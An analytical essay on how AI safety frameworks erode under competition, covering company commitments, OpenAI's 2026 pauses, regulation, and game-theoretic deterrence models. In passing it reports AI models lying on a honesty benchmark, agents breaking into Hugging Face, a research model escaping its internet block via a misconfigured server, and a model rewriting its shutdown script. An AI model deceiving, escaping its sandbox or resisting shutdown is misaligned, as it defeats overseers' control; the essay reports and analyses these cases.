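The Midas Project, a campaign group, has collected alleged breaches of these frameworks, and Gallagher's article is the group's own account. It lists only cases in which the group thinks companies broke their promises, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies comply. But in three of these cases, the companies gave informative defenses.

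**xAI's limit on lying.** Elon Musk's company xAI published its first full safety framework on August 20, 2025, with "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize" (xAI (2025)). One of these concerned MASK, a set of questions that tests whether a model knowingly makes false statements. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the blog AI Lab Watch, a model had to lie less than half the time for xAI to release it. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. In the model's safety documentation, quoted in the LessWrong copy of the post, xAI argued that the model was for programming, that few people would use it as a general assistant, and that its dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's.

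xAI hadn't written the exception into its rule, though it may have been sensible. Gallagher argues that lying is more dangerous in an AI that acts on its own while writing software. The limit was also very loose. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed with a score of 49 percent. By April 2026 xAI was using a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), so outsiders can't directly compare newer scores with the old limit.

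**OpenAI's coding model.** OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "High" for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards". Under its Preparedness Framework, these included protections against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without these protections.

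OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported in February. In its view, a model needs the extra protections only if it can also work on its own over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, Gallagher reports, so it could not say with confidence whether a model met this condition. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the original wording was clear. Five months later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned the same protections, according to Fortune (2026). This doesn't prove that the missing protections would have prevented the attack.

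On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

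Each of the three companies argued that its rule didn't cover the model in question, rather than openly rejecting the rule. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. By the time critics had made their case, customers were already using the models.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also showed in 2026 that a company can stop some of its work for safety without a government order. On August 7 it determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Fortune called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety.

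The pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18, and many other Astra jobs had to wait until they met new security standards. The company also began monitoring models' actions far more closely, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. By September 11, about five weeks after the warning, it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

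A few days before OpenAI announced its pause on August 18, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI's new controls soon failed. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a misconfigured server and used it to query an outside chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that staff were expected to pause a suspicious run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

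This time OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal runs of its most advanced models until October 1. During those 11 days it had its own AI agents try to escape, and they found flaws that it hadn't known about. Its most advanced models now use a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent than its predecessor, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

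On September 28, the day it announced that delay, the company proposed a more lasting rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous. By November it had introduced safety cases, and it now also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That fixes only part of September's problem, because the 35 seconds don't include the time before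 someone or something gives the order.

These pauses partly contradict Karnofsky's February prediction. He didn't believe any leading company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a safety framework. OpenAI did pause, at least partly because of one, but only for weeks. The September pause may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The company may therefore have had other uses for some of its chips.

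Moonshot showed a different kind of restraint when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, because this made the product itself less capable. The model was still a large step, though somewhat smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### What governments did

The most forceful government action against a leading developer in 2026 was probably California's suit against OpenAI on November 16, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission had begun investigating that summer, when leading developers were already under scrutiny because their models had escaped from test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite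 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes. Subpoenas are demands for information and don't show that either company did anything wrong.

None of these actions targeted a gain in capability itself. California's complaint concerns what OpenAI's agents did to another company and how OpenAI ran its tests. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but a developer whose models improve slightly every month deceives nobody if it describes them accurately. SB 53 sets no limit on how capable a model can be.

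A developer faces more legal risk if it breaks a published promise. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and a consumer protection agency could treat a broken safety promise as deception. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is what one would expect if the company had recognized the second incentive.

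OpenAI's pause in August is the clearest case in the 2026 record of someone stopping work partly because of a model's measured ability. Even in this case, the company named the attack on Hugging Face as one of two developments behind its decision, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The evaluation of Astra might have been enough on its own, since the framework called for a pause, but the attack must have made it much harder to carry on as usual.

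This fits the theory of small steps fairly well, since a slightly better model, unlike an intrusion, usually has no victim to complain. The danger is that agencies learn to respond only after harm, when the capabilities behind it may already be common.

### Learning or erosion?

Companies may have moved their limits because keeping them was a competitive disadvantage, or because experience showed that the limits were badly drawn. If competition were the only reason, limits should mostly loosen, and this should happen just before they would start to restrict what companies do. If companies were only learning from experience, some limits should also tighten, and changes should follow new evidence even when it is inconvenient.

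Some changes to the limits look like learning from experience. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who tried out a model built for long-running tasks in July 2026 saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical. Rules from then were likely to need some repair. Anthropic's gray zone is also real, and METR had similar trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol.

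But uncertainty doesn't explain which way Anthropic moved. In May 2025 the company couldn't tell whether its model had crossed a threshold, so it added safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason not to promise a pause. Anthropic could add classifiers even if its competitors didn't, but pausing alone might have meant giving up its place among the leading companies. The timing also points to competition. Karnofsky wanted the change made early, partly because he thought abandoning the commitment at the last possible moment would send a worse signal, and he expected that moment to come relatively soon.

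Karnofsky answers that a lone pause would do little good, because he believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. If he is right, competition made the old promise a bad design. He allows that a slowdown might make sense if everyone else could be relied on to do the same. Gallagher condemns the change Karnofsky led, but she thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. The two therefore largely agree about the cause. Competition is probably the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and learning explains more of what replaced it.

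OpenAI's record is consistent with this. The company has tightened its rules on how it runs and monitors models, which add expense and delay but let development continue. It is rewriting the framework that required it to stop at a given capability, and the new version will show whether OpenAI keeps that commitment.

If competition is the main obstacle, companies should welcome a limit that applies to all of them, and they say they do. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui reports. OpenAI has also promised to push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. But asking for such a limit commits a company to little until a government offers one. Gallagher notes that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would override state AI laws without creating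 any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

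## How does erosion by many developers differ from probing by one challenger?

Many developers can wear down a limit as thoroughly as one determined challenger, and they are usually harder to stop because punishing one may not restrain the others. The definition in *Salami Tactics* doesn't fit them because it requires a lasting rivalry between the same actors. AI developers come and go, few see their regulators as rivals, and the firm that takes the next step is often not the one that took the last.

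| | One challenger | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the total? | The challenger, which took every step | Nobody, since each developer took only a few |
| Is there a plan? | Usually, or at least an ambition | No, and erosion doesn't require one |
| Who learns when the deterrer does nothing? | Mainly the challenger, which took a risk to find out | Every developer that is watching, at no risk |
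| Does punishing one stop the rest? | Stopping the challenger ends the erosion | Only if the others change course too |
| Is "others already did it" available as an excuse? | Rarely, since the earlier steps were its own | Yes, and it is often true |
| Who could restore the earlier state? | Often the challenger, by giving back what it took | No single developer |

### Blame, excuses and going back

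Suppose a state moves a border fence ten times, a mile at a time. Its neighbor can hold that government responsible for all ten moves. If ten developers each make AI slightly more dangerous, a regulator can't hold any one of them responsible for the whole change. Each is responsible for about a tenth, which may be too little to justify a penalty.

The difference in planning is smaller than the table suggests. Maass doesn't require a challenger to plan its campaign in advance, since early successes can create unforeseen opportunities. But a single challenger keeps its gains and can build on them, whereas one developer's step may hurt the next developer by taking its customers, while making the next developer's step easier to defend.

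Developers usually defend a step by saying that others have already done the same. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they mention is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated.

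DeepSeek has written a version of the excuse into its rules. Under a policy it published on December 3, 2026, it compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It makes separate comparisons for hacking, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the strongest open one, DeepSeek can publish its weights under standard procedures. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek must analyze whether it crosses any red lines, add safeguards and get approval from an ethics committee. A model that needs the committee's approval on Monday could therefore no longer need it on Friday if another company publishes a stronger open one in between. The top tier, for models that reach the level of the leading closed ones, does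 include a fixed test. DeepSeek must show a margin of safety below critical thresholds, but it relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits.

A single challenger has to risk retaliation to learn what a deterrer will tolerate. When there are many developers, firms that would never take that risk can watch what happens to one that does. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, every other developer could see what followed. The lesson is imperfect, since a government that ignores a start-up might still act against Google. But the deterrer learns even less, because steps taken by ten different firms reveal little about what an eleventh wants, whereas repeated steps by one state are good evidence of its ambitions.

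Erosion by many developers is also harder to reverse. France could give back the Italian province it had occupied in 1945, but no developer can take back a capability that several others also offer. Even removing open-weight models from ordinary businesses could be slow. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a congressional report that expects the removal of Chinese models from American companies to take several years and cost taxpayers billions, if the models become as common as equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE once was. The estimate may be high, because the legislators behind it want American firms to avoid the models.

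Downloaded copies of a model lack the filters that surround the hosted version. ChinaTechNews reports a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the company's filters on and 40 percent of the time without them.

### When punishing one developer is worthwhile

Maass's condition for accepting a step, r > v(i + x), can be extended to a crowd by dividing the further losses, x, into two parts, those from the same developer's later steps and those from everyone else's. The extension is made here and is not Maass's. Punishing one developer is worthwhile when

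r < v(i + f + s × o)

As before, r is the punisher's loss from punishing, v is the chance that punishing works, and i is the loss from the current step. The same developer's future steps would add a loss of f, and the other developers' future steps would add o. The spillover, s, is the share of the other developers' future steps that punishing this developer prevents. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the others pay attention only if the punishment works.

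In this version of the earlier example, r is still 4 and v is still 0.5, but ten developers replace the one challenger. Each wants to take a single step that adds a loss of 1. When the first one acts, i is 1, f is 0 and o is 9. Punishing it is worthwhile if 4 < 0.5 × (1 + 9s), so s must be more than 7/9, or about 78 percent.

| Other developers that hold back after one is punished | Average saving | Cost of punishing | Worth punishing? |
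|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 0.5 | 4 | No |
| 3 of 9 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 7 of 9 | 4 | 4 | Break-even |
| 8 of 9 | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

The bottom row is equivalent to facing one challenger who wants all ten slices, because the first response protects them all. With no spillover, the deterrer has to punish all ten developers separately, which costs 40 and saves at most 5.

A deterrer facing one challenger of uncertain ambition also had to be about 78 percent sure that the challenger would take all ten slices. The arithmetic is the same with a crowd of developers, but the deterrer needs to know whether punishing the first would stop the other nine, rather than whether more steps are coming. If punishment wouldn't stop them, the deterrer gains nothing by punishing the first, even if it is certain that all the others will act.

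Waiting makes punishment less worthwhile here too. If the deterrer ignores the first developer and punishes the second, it comes out ahead only if more than seven of the remaining eight hold back. If it waits for the third, it can at best break even, and only if all seven remaining developers hold back.

It also helps if the deterrer loses less by punishing. If it lost 2 instead of 4, punishing one developer would be worthwhile as long as more than three of the nine others then held back. If it lost only 0.4, it could punish all ten for a total loss of 4 and save 5, even if this deterred none of the others.

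The number of developers matters mainly because it affects the total at stake. If fifty developers each added 1 unit, a spillover of just over 14 percent would be enough, because there would be much more to save. If a hundred developers shared the original 10 units, the deterrer would again need a spillover of nearly 80 percent. That would probably be harder to get, since a firm may hardly notice the punishment of one developer among a hundred.

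Punishing one developer can deter others. The deterrer may gain a reputation for punishing, or a court ruling against one company may worry others under the same law. This spillover probably doesn't extend to developers the deterrer can't reach. A California judgment against OpenAI might make Anthropic more careful, but a Chinese company that publishes its weights would have much less to fear from it.

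Spillover can also be negative. If the punished developer withdraws its model and a competitor takes an extra step to win its customers, the deterrer has prevented one step but caused another. It has borne the burden of punishing without reducing the total number of steps. Karnofsky raises this kind of worry when he argues against a lone pause on the grounds that close competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

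### A limit that nobody can locate

A group might restrain itself, with no one to deter it, if all its members expected a disaster once their combined steps passed a certain point. Economists have tested this idea with climate change games in which a group must together do enough to avoid a tipping point.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose. A player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which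 was binding, and then bought their chips in a single round.

For some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips, or 15 each. If a group split this equally, each player finished with €32.50, compared with €20 if everyone bought only the cheap chips. For the other groups, the computer drew the threshold at random from a range centered on 150, after the players had bought their chips.

| Threshold | What one more €1 chip was worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
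|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completed the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The second column, which follows from the rules of the game, shows why cooperation collapsed. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents to someone who could lose €15. The chip also pays its buyer 5 cents, but it costs €1, so each player does better to leave it to somebody else. Buying a chip breaks even when the range is about 16 chips wide. Cooperation mostly survived when the range was slightly narrower than that and failed when it was slightly wider, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. In the 145-to-155 game, the six groups that weren't certain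 of avoiding disaster still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it.

The same chip was worth €8 to the group, because all ten members benefited. If one person had owned all ten accounts, it would have made sense to buy that chip and to keep buying even in the widest range, where each chip was worth €2 to the group. A single actor has good reason to stay well clear of a hidden danger, but ten actors may walk into it together even though each of them fully understands the risk.

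Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter much less. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that it did not affect cooperation. Developers who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be might therefore still cooperate if they agreed on where the danger began. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a working paper later published by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold generally reduced success, with a particularly large drop when players also didn't know how likely each possible value was.

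Real developers can watch each other and adjust, unlike players in a single-round game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could give up to $4 a round, and everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group fell short. When the groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of them reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent of them raised $120.

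Two other sets of groups started with that wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 barely helped, with 40 percent of groups reaching $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70 percent reached $120, but with only ten groups in each version of the game, the improvement over no warning could have been due to chance.

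A larger experiment qualifies these results. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five. When the threshold required about half of the group's money, all the groups reached it if they knew where it was, and 80 percent did if they didn't. When it required three-quarters, the figures were 64 and 28 percent. The uncertain range was narrower than in earlier experiments, which may be why most groups reached the cheaper threshold even without knowing where it was. But more than a third of groups failed to reach the more expensive threshold even when they knew where it was.

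This resembles the change to Anthropic's policy, in which the company kept its classifiers and dropped its promise to pause. It suggests that a crowd of developers may respect a limit that requires them to give up little, even if its exact place is unclear, but will probably cross one that requires them to give up a lot. For AI, the uncertainty is closer to the worst case in the experiments. Nobody knows which level of capability would lead to a catastrophe, and there are no agreed odds. Better tests would help only if they located the danger quite precisely before developers reached it.

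Players in the games were identical, risked small sums, and were all hurt equally if the group crossed the threshold, whereas an AI developer may expect large profits from being first and may doubt that there is a threshold at all. Both differences probably make cooperation harder among developers. On the other hand, the players had no means of punishing each other. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it isn't enough and countries need some means of enforcement. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade.

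The results also bear on vague red lines, which can work well against one challenger. Delaney points out that nobody has spelled out what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is probably more cautious because some response is possible. Russia would lose the jet if it misjudged. A vague threat could restrain many developers in the same way if the deterrer punished whichever one went too far. It would work much less well if the response depended on the developers' combined steps, as a ban on the whole industry might, because each developer would gain the full benefit of its own step and share the risk of provoking the ban with everyone else.

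### A state behind many firms

Sometimes one challenger is behind what looks like erosion by many. President Madison's agents, for example, stirred up the settlers and rebels who wore down Spanish rule in Florida.

The chairmen of two congressional committees make a similar argument about China. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party call open-weight releases a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. If they are right, a deterrer should treat releases by different Chinese companies as parts of a single salami-slicing campaign. But state support doesn't show that Beijing chooses what each company releases, and companies have commercial reasons to give models away.

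Beijing's own position seems unsettled. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source, then called for security and control in his next point (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). That month officials also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

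In October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of controlled exports. Companies would have to register before exporting them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). An account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had already registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites and apps. The government mainly wants to oversee the transfer of the models themselves, which nobody can undo.

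The draft is largely about protecting Chinese data and security, and most AI technology would remain free to export. But a government that can require registration can also refuse it, so Beijing may be able to stop a whole group of firms even if it doesn't direct them. A foreign deterrer could then put pressure on one government instead of on each company.

In the numerical example, suppose nine of the ten developers need the same government's permission. A deterrer with an even chance of persuading that government saves 4.5 on average, which is more than the 4 it loses. If the government controls only six of them, the average saving is 3, which is less than the loss. The government is a simpler target, but the deterrer is likely to lose far more by pressuring a major power than by fining a company.

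The United States looks more like a group of developers than a single challenger. Delaney treats both countries as single actors for simplicity, but thinks this fits China better because independent private companies make many of the key decisions in America. He expects the American government to get more involved if China begins to sabotage its AI projects. Such retaliation could therefore help turn many separate developers into a single challenger.

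### If most firms follow a leader

A deterrer may need to stop only the leader if the other developers depend on it. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company can extract capabilities by training its own model on a stronger model's answers. If most followers worked this way, holding back the leader would also hold back the followers, perhaps by a lot.

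But the followers wouldn't stop at once. Suppose the leader has reached level 10 and the followers are at level 7. If a deterrer freezes the leader, the followers can still reach level 10 by copying what already exists. Stopping the leader would therefore protect a threshold at level 12 for a time, but not one at level 9 that applies to open-weight models. The best open-weight models are close behind, so they might catch up quickly. The deterrer would also have to stop three American companies, since any of them could take over the lead.

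It is hard to tell how dependent the followers are. Jing (2026), in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate*, reports that in September 2026 Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment while American executives were warning that development might need to slow down. But nobody had forced the American companies to stop, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do if somebody did. OpenAI's partial pause in August didn't immediately spread even to Anthropic.

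Under rules like DeepSeek's, deterring one developer could also restrain others somewhat. If a deterrer persuades the leading open-weight developer to hold back a model, the strongest open model doesn't improve, and DeepSeek's next model is more likely to need the ethics committee's approval. DeepSeek also can't justify releasing it by saying that others have already done the same.

### What a crowd can't do

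Competing developers can't plan together as Rákosi's party could, which gives a regulator some advantages. They can't agree to stay just below the point that would provoke a response, or to wait until the regulator is busy with something else, so one of them may eventually take a step that a careful planner would have avoided. They also can't easily threaten to retaliate together, so punishing one firm is usually less dangerous than punishing a state.

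Each of many developers also has less to gain than a single challenger. The penalty of 3 in the earlier example failed to deter a challenger who wanted all ten slices, but it would deter ten developers who each want one, provided they believe it will be imposed. They may doubt that if they notice that the deterrer would lose more by punishing any one of them than it would save.

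## Must a deterrer punish marginal steps to hold a threshold?

A deterrer can hold a threshold without punishing every marginal step, but it usually can't ignore them all. Strategists have defended four policies: punishing every step, staying vague about the limit, leaving the response partly to chance, and letting small steps go in order to resist a large one. Each can work against a single challenger, but all four are harder to carry out against many developers.

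### Punishing every step

The case for punishing every step is that people learn what a limit means by watching what happens to those who cross it. If a first small violation goes unpunished, the challenger keeps its gain and learns that the deterrer will tolerate that much. The deterrer also has the most left to protect at the first step, as in the ten-slice example.

Letting a step pass can also weaken a deterrer's other promises. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling retells how Rome declined to defend Saguntum, an allied town in Spain, and Hannibal destroyed it. When Rome later sought an alliance with the Volciani, another Spanish people, their elder advised the Romans to look for friends somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. Similarly, a regulator that overlooks a broken safety rule may find that firms stop taking its reporting rules seriously.

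In theory, a deterrer who threatens to punish even the slightest trespass may never have to punish anyone. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only when it fails. If every developer believed the threat, none would trespass.

Some threats fail even though the challenger never meant to defy them. The challenger may have misunderstood the warning or lost the ability to stop. This could happen often in AI, since a developer can pass a capability threshold without knowing it. A deterrer that punishes every step therefore punishes honest mistakes along with deliberate tests of the limit.

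The deterrer also has to punish challengers who were about to stop. In the earlier ten-slice example, the deterrer lost 4 by retaliating, retaliation had an even chance of working, and each slice was worth 1. Suppose 100 challengers each take a first slice, and half of them mean to take all ten. The deterrer loses 400 by punishing all 100. The slices at stake are worth 550, and half the punishments work, so it saves 275 and ends up 125 worse off than if it had done nothing. If it lost 2 per punishment instead of 4, it would end up 75 better off, but it would still have punished 50 challengers who only wanted one slice.

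This calculation leaves out observers, and there are more of them when there are many developers. They help the deterrer only if watching enforcement changes what they do. If it doesn't change their behavior enough, the deterrer will probably give up enforcing a limit when the burden of enforcement exceeds the value of what the limit protects.

Governments routinely punish small violations when each punishment takes little money or effort. A city can issue a parking ticket without guessing the driver's long-term intentions. Research on crime gives this approach some support. In a review of that research, Tyler (2025) reports that the likelihood of punishment affects behavior most, followed by its speed and then its severity. A modest penalty that nearly always follows a violation may therefore deter more than a severe one that rarely does.

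For AI developers, the penalty would have to be easy for the regulator to impose and still large enough for a firm to notice. California's maximum penalty under SB 53 probably isn't large enough for the largest firms. Routine penalties also need a rule that officials can check without much argument, such as a reporting deadline. They suit a failure to file a report much better than a model that slightly exceeds a limit on hacking ability.

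### Staying vague

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to critics who say that MAIM can't deter without a clear red line. They argue that MAIM already has a usable line, at fully automated AI research, and that a precise one isn't necessary. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Although nobody has defined "sufficiently destructive", nobody has taken down the American power grid.

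Their other example is the law, which constrains people with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile. This is a fair point about salami tactics, since a challenger facing a precise rule knows exactly how far it can safely go.

The power grid is a less convincing example of holding a line against small steps, because shutting it down would be an enormous act and rivals may have refrained for many reasons. Foreign hackers often break into American companies and agencies, and nobody expects nuclear retaliation for that. The vague threat may be preventing a catastrophe without deterring smaller intrusions.

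Vagueness about the penalty probably deters much better than vagueness about the limit, which may explain the apparent contradiction between Hendrycks and Khoja and Altman's finding that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a gray area. An ambiguous border leaves doubt about whether the limit applies. When a Russian jet enters a NATO country's airspace, everyone knows it shouldn't be there, and only the response is uncertain. AI developers mostly face vagueness about the limit, because they usually argue that the rule doesn't cover their model.

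A clearer line doesn't fully solve this either. With nuclear weapons, a government can pick a physical act as its red line, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller study how a state can exploit weaknesses in each of these lines to advance its program while limiting the punishment. In his slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman calls a clear public warning "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, as in West Berlin, where a challenger couldn't advance without running into Western troops. He warns that setting up a tripwire can provoke the other side. The nearest equivalent for AI might be foreign inspectors in a datacenter. A government would have to expel them before it could train a forbidden model in secret, and it couldn't easily pass off an expulsion as a small step.

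A deterrer can also show where its line is by responding early and mildly. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, well before any strike on American power plants, which would leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same argument and add that the response tests the rival. If the rival hardens its datacenters and refuses to talk, it has revealed a good deal about its intentions. In the ten-slice example, the deterrer learned this too late to use it, and a mild early response could reveal it sooner.

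Such a response works as a message only if the other side recognizes it as one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, and that may be true if the aim is only to delay a project. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about the limit. The deterrer also has to judge when to act, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute expresses doubt that either side would know when an AI threshold had been reached. In 1949 some American officials didn't believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, even though aircraft had collected radioactive samples from the test.

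Responding early also has risks. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025), who study how international crises begin, find some indication that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, because the sides often don't yet understand each other. Delaney raises the opposite problem, that the United States might ignore a Chinese warning because so many of China's "final warnings" have had little consequence.

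When the challengers are firms, vagueness has one advantage, because courts can settle what a loose word means and each ruling makes it clearer to everyone else. But courts often consider what others in an industry do when they decide what is reasonable. If most developers have weakened a safeguard, a firm that weakens it too will look more reasonable than it would have a few years earlier, so the legal standard can erode as industry practice does.

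Firms may also expect a regulator to overlook them. Suppose a regulator has the staff to pursue two firms a year, and being pursued hurts a firm ten times as much as the step benefits it. If ten firms cross the line, each has a 20 percent chance of being pursued, so crossing isn't worth it. If 100 firms cross, the chance falls to 2 percent, which makes crossing worthwhile. Each firm does best by copying the rest, so a limit that has held for years could collapse quickly once enough firms had crossed it.

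Some firm is also likely to misread a vague threat. If each of ten firms has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the regulator doesn't mind, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will. The most optimistic firm goes first, and the others watch. A regulator could counter this by announcing that it will pursue the first two firms to cross, so that no firm would want to be early. But it would have to define crossing, which would remove much of the vagueness, and the promise would be weaker if many firms crossed on the same day.

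### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed that when a threat is too terrible to be believed, a deterrer can instead threaten a risk that the outcome will happen. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and a surprisingly small risk can be enough.

Suppose a step is worth 1 to the challenger. If the deterrer responds, the challenger gets nothing from the step and loses 50. With a probability p of a response, the step is worth

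(1 − p) − 50p

on average. That is negative whenever p is more than 1/51, or about 2 percent, so a 3 percent chance of a response should be enough. Schelling's general formula is 1/(1 + X), where X is what the challenger would lose.

The deterrer benefits from keeping the chance of a response low. Suppose that a threat that works is worth 1 to the deterrer, that the deterrer too would lose 50 if it carried out the threat, and that one challenger in ten will take the step regardless. Threatening a certain response would leave the deterrer 4.1 worse off on average than making no threat, because one time in ten it would have to respond. Threatening a 3 percent chance of a response would leave it 0.75 better off. In this example, any chance above 18 percent is worse than no threat.

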